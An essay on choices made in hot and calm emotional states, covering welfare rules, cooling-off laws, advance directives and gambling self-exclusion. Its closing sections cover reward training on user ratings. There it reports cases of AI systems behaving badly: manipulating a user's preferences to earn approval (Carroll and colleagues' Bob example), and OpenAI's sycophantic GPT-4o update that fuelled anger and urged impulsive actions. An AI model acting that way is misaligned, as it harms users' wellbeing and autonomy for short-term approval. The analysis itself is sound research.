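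But the aroused person's better knowledge covers only part of the outcome. Ahab knows what the next minute will be like but has no special insight into the years afterwards. People in hot states also misjudge calm ones. The hungry bidders, for example, offered too much for snacks they would eat when full. The strength of an urge also doesn't measure how much good will come of satisfying it. Loewenstein points out that evolution favours reproduction, not happiness, so hunger only has to make an animal eat, even if the animal is miserable throughout.

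The aroused person may also be right about things that have nothing to do with pain. Calm judgement can be timid or merely conventional. Schelling mentions a drunken man who says what he thinks of his employer and claims that his sober self never had the courage. Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, gives the example of someone who donates to charity after seeing a picture of a starving child. Such a picture can prompt more donations than accurate statistics do. It would be odd to call the gift a mistake just because the donor was in a hot state, since the picture may have made the donor take seriously something they already knew.

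Cowen makes the fullest case against calm control. He contrasts a "rule-oriented self", which imposes regularity on behaviour, with an "impulsive self", which favours spontaneity, and he sees no reason to presume that a person is better off when the rule-oriented self wins. His extreme example is Kant, who timed his walks, meals and studies to the minute. Kant ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning and ignore any plea for more sleep. His biographer thought that anxiety about rules eventually drove all spontaneity out of Kant's life. Cowen also repeats Richard Burt's example of a person who stops scratching their face by keeping both hands busy, and then develops a facial tic.

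Such rigidity may arise because self-control can depend on treating each choice as a precedent. A dieter who thinks that one slice of cake today will lead to a slice every day has a strong reason to refuse it, but for the same reason can never make an exception, even when it would do no harm. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) describes this linking of successive choices as the most effective way to make them consistent. It compares the links to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each choice affects whether later ones will cooperate, and warns of "compulsive side-effects".

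Cowen concedes that prudence should probably win where alcohol and hard drugs are concerned. His examples also give good reasons to distrust excessive discipline but weaker ones to trust arousal, because following rules is different from being calm. If anxiety drove Kant's routines, Kant was following rules in something like a hot state. Schelling's anorexic patients, whose fear of fat has become a phobia, are an even clearer case of strong emotion driving strict self-control. People can also be bolder when they are calm. A novice parachutist wants to jump while on the ground but loses courage at the door of the aeroplane.

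The dispute matters for public policy because governments sometimes justify restrictions by claiming to help people carry out their own prudent wishes. Whitman and Rizzo cite Cowen's paper in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* (2015).

### Whether there is one true preference to find

Deciding which preference should govern is simpler if the person has a single true preference that pain, hunger or inhibition hides. Schelling thought that looking for one might be the wrong way to frame the problem. A patient who at night wants to die and by day wants to live may mean it both times. A bystander then has to give both wishes fair consideration, much as if they belonged to two people.

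Schelling also found that the way he described such a patient changed which side people took. When Schelling spoke of a strong desire for life at one time and a strong desire for death at another, people sided with life. They were more open to the patient's wish to die when he spoke of a preference for death and a horror of dying, because the horror resembled Ahab's fear of the iron. These responses came from discussion, not an experiment, but they suggest that bystanders can decide the question by their choice of words without realizing it.

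Many economists assume that a person has a true preference. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. This is called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it relies on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell whose faults keep the agent from getting what it wants.

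They test the idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. Removing every flaw in Joe's reasoning produces SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but otherwise feels as Joe does. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still have no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he breaks no rule of logic by taking whichever is at the front. Correcting Joe's errors would then reveal no stable preference, because he never had one.

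Hunger, like a food's position on the counter, can change what people choose without giving them a reason to choose it. Infante and colleagues discuss the Amsterdam employees who chose snacks a week ahead. Being hungry on the day they chose was no reason to want a different snack the following week, so something was wrong if their choices depended on it. But as Infante and colleagues point out, this does not tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

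Infante and colleagues raise a similar objection to models with a hot and a cold mode. They argue that economists use psychology to explain errors but assume the cold mode is rational without explaining how. Some defend the division by citing the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic processes, so it may not be able to produce consistent preferences by itself.

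People can still make mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical energy has plainly made one, because everyone prefers a lower price, but there is no agreed ranking of cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues also allow that the hot and cold division may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their argument against the division is therefore strongest where good reasons are finely balanced. Unlike SuperReasoner, a heroin user who is about to lose a home and a family may have reasons to quit that are strong enough to settle the choice.

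The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the writers Infante and colleagues criticised, regards preferences as evidence of wellbeing but denies that wellbeing consists in satisfying them. Infante and colleagues later acknowledged, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how the person arrived at them. On this account, economists can ask what someone's preferences would be if they were coherent without supposing that a rational agent is hidden inside. That answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't establish whether the hot or the cold state should govern, because the diner could become coherent by giving up either the wish for cake or the resolution.

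When a person chooses differently hungry than full, economists who judge welfare by people's choices find it hard to satisfy two principles at once. One is that what is good for a person should not vary with the context of the choice. The other is consumer sovereignty, which lets people's own choices decide what is good for them. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main difference between these economists' approaches is which principle they rely on.

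### Six rules and four cases

Without a hidden preference to appeal to, we can compare rules by what they would have us do. The table applies six of them to four people:

- The diner who resolved to skip dessert is now hungry and wants the cake. After subtracting the harm to health, eating it is worth 3 by the diner's hungry tastes and −3 by the tastes the diner had at lunch.
- A woman who said during pregnancy that she wanted to avoid anaesthesia asks for it in labour.
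- A recovering heroin user craves a dose that will do more harm later than it gives pleasure now.
- An office worker has read an insulting email and wants to send a furious reply, after promising himself never to answer while angry.

| Rule | Dessert | Pain relief in labour | Drug craving | Angry message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the calm state | Skip it | Withhold it | Abstain | Don't send |
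| Trust the state in which the person will live the outcome | Eat it | Give it | Divided: the high comes now, most of the harm later | Mostly don't send |
| Maximise experienced wellbeing | Eat it | Probably give it | Abstain, unless abstaining is agony | Usually don't send |
| Count only choices that agree across states | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict, unless we discard choices made while craving | No verdict, unless we discard choices made in anger |
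| Weigh both states' preferences | A tie at equal weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Follow the person's own view of which state to trust | Depends on the diner | Depends on the woman | Usually abstain | Usually don't send |

Trusting the calm state always gives an answer, and it works well for the craving and the message. With dessert, it makes the diner act on a poor forecast. In labour, it would leave a woman in pain because of a wish she formed without feeling that pain.

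Those two failures make it attractive to trust the preferences people have in the state in which they will experience the outcome. The diner will taste the cake while hungry and the woman will feel the pain in labour, so their present wishes count. The office worker will be calm when he faces the consequences of his message, so his present wishes count for less. Schelling thinks people normally reason this way about their future. When they book a ski holiday in summer, for example, they go by what they will want in winter.

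The rule gives the wrong result for the traveller who asks for a room without a television. He will be in the mood for the film while he watches it, so under the rule he should get the television he is trying to avoid. We could reply that he will also live through the next morning, when he is tired. But then he experiences the outcome in two states, as the heroin user does, and the rule doesn't specify how to balance them.

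A choice can also put people in a state in which they approve of it. Cowen cites a 1987 study of qat, a mildly stimulating leaf that nearly 80% of people in North Yemen chewed regularly. Fewer than half of the heavy users were dissatisfied with their habit or wanted to stop. The rest may approve of the habit because qat suits them, or because the habit has shaped what they want. If we trust the preferences people have in their usual state, we have to accept that approval either way.

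If we maximise experienced wellbeing, we don't have to choose which wishes to respect, because we add up how good or bad each moment feels. The hungry diner in the earlier example has utility −4 without the cake and 4 − 5 = −1 with it, so eating the cake is better. For the heroin user, the sum depends on how painful it is to abstain, as the earlier comparison between the hot mode and extreme distress showed. Bernheim and Rangel use this standard to reach their policy results, including their verdict on soma.

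The numbers are hard to obtain. Schelling tried to decide whether an hour of agony was worth Ahab's remaining years. Each time he tried to imagine the pain, he gave in to it, so he abandoned the comparison to stay on the side of the Ahab who wanted to live. He concluded that he could not make this judgement for himself, just as he could not weigh one person's pain against another person's life. Asking people how happy they are does not avoid the problem. Infante and colleagues describe evidence that people's judgements of their satisfaction with life depend on what has their attention at the time. A report made in pain and one made in comfort may therefore conflict just as the choices did.

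Adding up feelings may also miss what a person cares about. The woman in labour might value giving birth without drugs for reasons unrelated to how it feels. Counting only the office worker's feelings also leaves out the colleague who receives the unkind email. In other cases, the harm left out can be far worse. Pennesi cites evidence linking unexpected football results to domestic violence, which no amount of satisfaction to the attacker could justify.

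Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009, which Infante and colleagues summarise. It separates the options from the circumstances of the choice that seem irrelevant to their value. For a cake that the diner will eat this evening while hungry, the diner's hunger when choosing would be one such circumstance. If a person prefers one option to another in all such circumstances, the preference counts as evidence of welfare, but if the preference changes, we accept that we do not know which option is better for them.

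The rule is sound when preferences in the two states agree. The diner presumably prefers fresh cake to stale cake at both lunch and dinner, and a heroin user may prefer a clean needle to a dirty one both when craving and when calm. A clinic could act on the preference for clean needles without deciding whether the user should take heroin. But the rule can't settle any of the four questions in the table, because preferences in the two states conflict on each of them.

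To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made under conditions that impair people's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out their intentions. That would probably remove choices made while craving or furious. But when a woman chooses differently before and during labour, the test could remove either choice. Pain may keep her from thinking about anything else, but before labour she may have been unable to take in what the pain would be like. Discarding only the choice she made in pain would again favour the calm state.

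Pennesi's model makes it possible to weigh both. It combines a cold utility u and a hot utility v in a single formula:

u_θ = (1 − φ(θ))u + φ(θ)v

Here θ is the strength of a cue, such as the size of an advertisement, and φ(θ) is the weight that the hot preferences receive. The weight is 0 when there is no cue and 1 when the cue is as strong as possible. For the diner, u is −3 and v is 3, so the combined value of eating the cake is 6φ − 3. If a faint smell sets φ to 0.3, the value is −1.2 and the diner skips dessert. If a strong smell raises φ to 0.8, the value is 1.8 and the diner eats the cake.

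Pennesi treats two welfare standards as equally plausible. The first is the cold utility alone, which means trusting the calm state, and the second is the combined utility. The second cannot be used to identify mistakes, because the diner always chooses the option with the highest combined utility. It also benefits whoever controls the cue, since a restaurant could make a dessert that is bad for the diner count as good by piping a stronger smell into the dining room.

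We could avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for instance at one half each, which would make the diner's case a tie. But the effect of equal weights depends on the scale used for each utility. Suppose we double every value of v and lower its weight from one half to one third, so that the weight on u rises to two thirds. The combined utility becomes two thirds of u plus two thirds of the original v, which ranks every option as before. Pennesi proves the general version of this result, so we can infer the two sets of preferences from choices, but not how strong one is relative to the other. Whoever picks the scale decides how much the hot state counts, which is a mathematical form of Schelling's problem of comparing two people.

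The remaining rule is to ask the person which state to trust. Unlike the other rules, this allows for differences between people. One woman may say before labour, "Ask me again at the time," while another asks the midwife to encourage her to continue without pain relief. Many recovering addicts have paid for treatment or taken disulfiram, which makes clear that they trust their calm preferences over their cravings.

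The obvious weakness is that a person's answer may change with their state. Someone who has never felt a strong craving may trust the calm state too much, and someone in a rage may insist that only anger has revealed the truth. But people in hot states do not always defend them. Loewenstein notes that people with phobias typically know that what they fear is harmless, even while the fear keeps them from acting on that knowledge. The heroin user who knew he was heading for disaster was in a similar position. When a person trusts the calm state both before and during the hot one, a bystander has good reason to do the same. This is the strongest ground for restraint any of the rules provides, and it does not require assuming that a rational agent is hidden inside the person.

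Ahab gives no such permission, and neither does a woman who says in labour that her earlier wish was a mistake. A bystander then has to consider how much harm each error would do. The office worker can still send his message if he waits until morning, but he can't take it back if he sends it tonight. The woman in labour, however, is harmed by the wait itself.

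## Cooling-off periods and advance directives

The angry office worker loses almost nothing by waiting until morning, so a rule that made him wait would be easy to defend. Consumer law gives some buyers a similar chance to reconsider. Other rules delay irreversible acts, or let people decide while calm how others should treat them later.

### The right to cancel a purchase

Early cooling-off laws were a response to door-to-door selling. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes testimony from 1971 about salesmen who stayed until people bought something just to get rid of them. A right to cancel favours the judgement that buyers reach after the salesman has gone.

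In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or workplace, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. The rule does not cover sales under $25 at home or under $130 at temporary locations. The commission treats it as unfair and deceptive for a door-to-door seller not to tell the buyer about the right to cancel.

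The European rule is broader. According to the European Union's *Returns* page, people who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and after the agreement for services. Buyers usually pay the return postage. Exceptions include concert tickets, fresh food and made-to-order goods.

Since 19 June 2026, a website or app that takes an order has also had to make it easy to withdraw, as ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) explains. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) notes that unclear forms had often made the right to withdraw hard to use.

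It matters when the cooling-off period starts. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, which Sovern summarises, 82% of buyers said their goods had arrived after the three-day period ended. They could reconsider the price in that time but could not try the product in an ordinary mood. In Europe the period starts on delivery, so someone who orders a coat on a freezing day can try it on in milder weather and still return it.

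American buyers rarely use their right to cancel. In 2010, Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses and found 155 that gave customers cancellation notices and would answer questions. Most were home-improvement contractors, and the rest were gyms. Of the 155, 35% said that customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. None of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned in the 1981 survey reported using the right.

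The right may still be useful despite these figures. Only seven buyers in the 1981 survey had been dissatisfied before their goods arrived, so most may have had nothing to regret. The businesses that agreed to talk to Sovern's assistants may also have been more scrupulous than those that refused. But Sovern doubts that such rare cancellations would deter a pushy seller.

Returns of online purchases are far more common. Rothenberg (2026), in *Rücksendungen online bestellter Artikel erreichen Höchststand*, reports that German customers sent back all or part of almost one in four parcels in 2025. About 90% of the returned items were fashion, and people often order clothes in several sizes to see which fits. Someone who orders three sizes and keeps one planned to return the other two, so high return rates are poor evidence that customers are reversing impulsive purchases after calming down.

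### Why people keep what they could return

Buyers may grow attached to a purchase before they decide whether to return it. The Carnegie Mellon mug experiment had a similar result at the University of Pittsburgh. Loewenstein and colleagues report that 22 people there predicted an average selling price of $3.27 for a mug, but wanted $4.56 once they owned it. Someone with those average values who bought the mug for $4 with a money-back guarantee would expect to prefer the refund, but would keep the mug once they owned it.

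A right to cancel could encourage people to make purchases they would otherwise avoid. When Sovern asked sellers whether customers were more willing to buy because they could cancel, 31% said yes and 58% said no.

Attachment is a weaker explanation when the goods have not arrived, although Sovern cites an experiment in which merely holding a restaurant coupon made people prefer that restaurant. People may fail to cancel simply because it takes effort. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) reports an Australian experiment that supports this. None of the participants who had to make contact to change their minds did so. When the researchers contacted people and offered them the same choice, 30% switched.

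Those 30% cannot have been very attached to their original choice, since a prompt was enough to change it. The exact figure may be unreliable, because the centre campaigns for stronger consumer protection, commissioned the research and published the headline results without a sample size.

Buyers may be more likely to use their right to cancel if sellers tell them about it in person. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% told Sovern's team that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and cancellations were uncommon in both.

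In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern said that cooling-off periods might not do much good but were relatively cheap. In his article, he warns that they may also lead lawmakers to think they have solved a problem when they have not.

### Making buyers wait

When buyers must wait before a sale, inertia works to their advantage, because the sale happens only if they come back. In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. The final law instead gave borrowers three days to cancel afterwards, and Sovern found no recorded reason for the change.

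Britain has tried a waiting period for guaranteed asset protection insurance, which car dealers sell alongside vehicles. If a car is stolen or damaged beyond repair, the policy covers certain losses that ordinary motor insurance does not. Between 2008 and 2012, insurers paid out only about £10 in claims for every £100 that customers spent on policies from dealers. Since September 2015, dealers have had to give customers written information about the insurance and then wait two clear days before completing the sale.

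Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, estimated that the change reduced dealers' sales of the insurance by 16–23%. The share of policies that people bought separately from a car rose only from 6% to 8%, which suggests that many customers decided they did not want the insurance. The fall in sales is much larger than the cancellation rates in Sovern's survey. But the information and the wait were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much the wait alone reduced sales.

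A waiting period is not always better than a right to return. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) compares the two when buyers have projection bias and a single seller sets the price.

Suppose a day's climbing course is worth 100 to people who feel motivated on the day and 10 to those who don't. On any day, 60% of people are motivated, and today's motivation says nothing about tomorrow's. The course is therefore worth 64 on average. With an α of 0.5, motivated customers expect it to be worth 82 and unmotivated ones expect 37. If running the course costs nothing, the seller earns most by setting these prices:

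| Rule | Price | Share of people who take the course | Average gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82 | 60% | −18 |
| Confirm after a wait | 37 | 100% | 27 |
| Refund available until the course begins | 100 | 36% | 0 |

With a wait, only the 36% who are motivated on both days would pay 82 for the course, so the seller earns more by cutting the price to 37 and selling to everyone. With a refund, customers take it only if they are motivated on the day, and the seller can charge them the full value of the course.

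If the price were fixed at 82, the refund would be the better rule. People would take the course only when it was worth 100 to them, and would gain 18. After a wait, those who confirmed would still be motivated and still overestimate the course, so they would lose 18 on average. The model also assumes that people claim every refund they should, but the evidence on attachment and inertia makes this doubtful.

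### Waiting periods for guns

The case for a wait is stronger when an impulsive act could kill someone. Some US states make people wait between buying a gun and receiving it, partly so that a suicidal crisis or a burst of anger can pass. The wait also gives the police time to look for people who are buying a gun for someone barred from owning one. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that, in January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia required all firearm purchasers to wait, and four other states required a wait for certain types of gun. State waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

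Estimates of the effect on suicide vary. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites a reduction of 7–11% in gun suicides, or 22–35 fewer deaths a year in the average state. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated a 2% reduction in gun suicides from the fifth year after a law began, with a 95% interval from a 9% reduction to a 6% increase. Its estimate for gun homicides was a 1% reduction, with a wider interval.

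The effect of waiting periods on handgun suicide is hard to measure. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015, but Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, points out that its handgun suicide rate had already been rising relative to eight states that kept their waits. Anyone who simply compared the rates before and after the repeal would wrongly attribute this earlier trend to it.

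A small reduction in suicides is plausible, but these estimates do not establish it. A waiting period cannot protect people who already own a gun, so its effect would be limited even if every buyer's crisis passed before the wait ended. Another drawback is that a buyer who faces a real and immediate threat must also wait.

### Asking for treatment in advance

A cooling-off period of a few days does little for a person whose hot state lasts for weeks. During mania, a person with bipolar disorder may spend their savings, take serious risks and refuse treatment because they feel well. A self-binding directive lets the person ask, while well, to be treated even if they later object. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang.

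The person and a clinician typically write down the signs of an episode, the treatment the person wants and the point at which it should stop. Someone also has to confirm that the person understands the decision. If the signs appear, the clinician can use the document to seek treatment the person now refuses. The Dutch Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has provided for such directives since 2020, but compulsory treatment still needs a court's authorisation. The court requirement protects people from misuse, though it may delay treatment they wanted to start early.

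The Mental Health Act 2025 takes a weaker approach in England and Wales. It provides for advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes for care during a crisis. Clinicians must consider those wishes but do not have to follow them.

In a study published in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder who took part in a British online survey. They found that 82% endorsed self-binding directives, 12% rejected them and 7% were ambivalent. Of those in favour, 89% explained that their thinking and behaviour became distorted when they were unwell.

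Most respondents were probably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records cold-state views. But many were drawing on their own past episodes, which makes their judgement better informed than a first-time guess. Stronger evidence would come from questioning people treated under a directive, both during the episode and after it, but such evidence is scarce.

A directive can go wrong if a clinician mistakes ordinary high spirits or a justified quarrel for mania. Relatives may press someone to sign, or the person's wishes may change without anyone updating the document. Forced treatment can also destroy the trust the person needs to seek help next time.

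### Why birth plans work differently

A birth plan also records a calm person's wishes for a later, more intense state, but it does not bind her. If a woman writes that she wants no anaesthesia but asks for it in labour, staff normally provide it when it is safe and available. Her later preference prevails, as it did for most of the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study.

Capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a decision, explains much of the difference. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply while the person can still decide. In a 1997 case, a woman known as MB agreed to a Caesarean but panicked at the needle for the anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal held that fear had temporarily left her unable to decide, so the doctors could lawfully proceed. It also made clear that fear or pain removes capacity only when it destroys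 the ability to decide, so severe pain is not enough by itself.

The consequences differ too. A woman who has an epidural may later regret missing the birth she had hoped for, but refusing her request would force her to endure pain that nobody could undo afterwards. Untreated mania can lead people to lose a job, a home or their life. Forced treatment also does lasting harm, though, so acting on the directive requires good evidence that an episode has begun.

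A woman who wants pain relief during labour is feeling the pain herself at the time, whereas a person with mania may enjoy the episode while the harm falls on their later self and often on their family. Many people write directives partly to prevent harm to their family, though that harm does not make their earlier wish more authentic.

Finally, the woman in labour knows how the pain feels, which she could only imagine when she wrote the plan. Someone in a manic episode knows how it feels but may not recognise where it is leading, whereas the same person, when well, can remember how earlier episodes ended. This argument is much weaker for someone who has had only one episode, or for a woman who has given birth before and has asked her midwife to encourage her to keep going when she first requests pain relief.

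The hardest case arises early in an episode, when a person shows the signs listed in the directive but still has capacity and refuses treatment. Treatment might do the most good at this point. Waiting until the person loses capacity may be too late to protect their savings, but treating them sooner lets an earlier decision override a refusal that would count in any other kind of medicine.

### Self-exclusion from gambling

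Gamblers can bind themselves less forcefully by asking a casino or a register of gambling companies to turn them away for a fixed period. In Britain, the GAMSTOP scheme covers all licensed online gambling. People choose a minimum period, such as six months or five years, and cannot end it early. The scheme favours the preferences they had when they signed up over those they have later. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to let drug users give up the right to buy drugs.

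In 2010, Sarah Nelson and colleagues published a study of 113 people who had joined Missouri's casino exclusion scheme four to ten years earlier. Most had reduced their gambling and had fewer problems with it. But half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after signing up got in. Nelson's team concluded that enrolling probably helped more than enforcement did.

The improvement may be partly due to timing, because people tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst and some would have cut down anyway. The study had no comparison group from which to estimate how many. But if the promise itself helped, the gamblers were not acting wholly automatically, because a person in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode would bet whenever a casino let them in.

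Online companies can check a customer's identity at every login, so breaches should be harder than at a crowded casino entrance. A determined gambler can still use an unlicensed site that does not check the register.

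## AI systems that learn from feedback given in different states

A chatbot usually has no record of what its users asked for in calmer moments, unlike a licensed gambling site, which has to check a register of people who asked to be turned away. An office worker who promised himself never to answer while angry can ask a chatbot to write his furious reply, then give the draft a thumbs-up. The company may use that click to train later versions, and in doing so it decides, knowingly or not, how much an angry person's approval should count.

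### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Many companies train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides this process into three stages. First, engineers train a language model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, engineers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

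The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training finds the scores that best explain how often each answer won its comparisons. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, engineers can train a model to predict the rating instead.

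The formula has no term for how people felt when they compared the answers. It assumes one fixed preference behind all the comparisons and treats disagreement as noise that will average out with enough data. A person whose preferences depend on their state does not fit this assumption.

Suppose the office worker often compares answer A, the furious reply, with answer B, a milder draft with advice to wait until morning. He prefers A 90% of the time when upset and 20% of the time when calm. If 60% of his comparisons come from upset moments, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of them. The reward model therefore scores A 0.49 higher than B, although he usually prefers B when calm.

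The result reverses if less than 3/7 of the comparisons (about 43%) come from moments when he is upset, even if his preferences in each state stay the same. Which preferences count therefore depends on how often he gives ratings in each state.

The share of ratings he gives while upset can also differ greatly from the share of time he is upset. If he is upset a tenth of the time but rates seven times as often when upset, those ratings make up 44% of the total, and A wins.

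The last stage of training can exaggerate the result. In an idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot. If λ is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first, a gap of 0.49 makes it give A about 99% of the time. Real training does not match this formula exactly, but the tendency is worrying because the 38% of comparisons that A lost have almost no influence on what the office worker receives.

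A reward model also takes the request as input, and the wording often shows when the user is angry. The model can then learn to score A higher after angry requests and B higher after calm ones. This avoids mixing his two sets of preferences, but the chatbot then gives him a furious reply whenever he is furious. In effect, the company has adopted a welfare standard that counts whichever preferences the person has at the time.

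### Raters, clicks and requests

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's requests. A rater who compares replies for the office worker has not received the insulting email, so the rater is cold with respect to his anger and may underestimate it. But raters also have states of their own, so one who has spent the morning reading about violence or self-harm may judge a comforting answer differently from one who has just started the day's work.

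Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that such effects will not cancel out if they push many raters in the same direction. Suppose strain affects raters in 20% of comparisons and makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer in those cases. A comforting answer that would have won half its comparisons now wins 53%. With the same penalty as before, the chatbot would give that answer 77% of the time.

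Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also make the same errors. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within the same group. Together they provide only as much information as 48 unconnected raters. The correlation makes the average error harder to measure, but doesn't make it larger.

These figures are hypothetical. The evidence that such work causes lasting strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label unsafe material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that it changes how raters compare chatbot answers. They propose looking for preferences that drift within a rater's session or after a run of distressing requests. If preferences stay steady after researchers control for changes in topic, model and instructions, their hypothesis becomes less likely.

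Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who has the feeling, so no one else has to judge on their behalf. However, people choose when to give ratings, and Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, notes that they are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as especially helpful or especially bad. If strong feeling makes a conversation stand out, people in hot states will give a disproportionate share of the ratings.

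Requests made in conversation take effect sooner. When the office worker types "make it harsher", the chatbot can comply in its next sentence without further training. His present state determines the response unless the chatbot has some reason to give weight to what he said earlier.

### When a system can change the user's state

So far the office worker's moods have changed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. But a chatbot can also calm people or make them angrier, and the training method may reward it for putting them in the state in which they approve of it.

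*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The standard model uses one reward function to score all actions. In this paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his original state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same action at +100. Leaving him alone earns the system 0, while showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and ten times earns 800. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given in his state at the time, will therefore convert him, against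 the wishes he had at the start. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

One possible defence is to have the system plan less far ahead. A system that considered only its next action would leave Bob alone, because its first move carries a penalty of 100. But Carroll and colleagues warn that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people, and the office worker example illustrates a related difficulty.

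Suppose that an upset user gives a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that take his side and 10% of answers that try to calm him. Taking his side keeps him upset, but a single calming answer settles him, and he then gives a thumbs-up to 80% of calming answers. Over ten answers, a system that always takes his side would get an average of 9 thumbs-up, while one that always gives calming answers would get 0.1 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.3. Taking his side also does better on the first answer, so a system that maximized only the next rating would do the same.

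Engineers could instead learn a person's preferences at the start and hold them fixed. The system would then gain nothing by giving Bob new preferences, but it could trap him in old ones. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A therapy chatbot trained on those early preferences may encourage the patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

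Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what a system should do when preferences change. Each one either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many settings. The mathematics alone does not determine which influence is bad, because the numbers that describe Bob could equally describe a man who dreads exercise but, once he has taken it up, would hate to stop. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises are possible, because people manage without a complete theory when they help friends whose wishes change.

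### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

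The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But if people approve of an answer in the moment and regret it later, a test that measures approval in the moment will miss the problem for the same reason the training did. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this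 the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that optimising for immediate approval can make a chatbot worse, but it does not isolate the effect of emotional states. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and gave only an early assessment. The company also did not report whether upset users rated the agreeable answers more highly than calm users did.

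### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined a related problem in 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. An automated system classified the conversations, without researchers reading them, for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. Asking Claude to script every message to a romantic partner is an example of the last kind.

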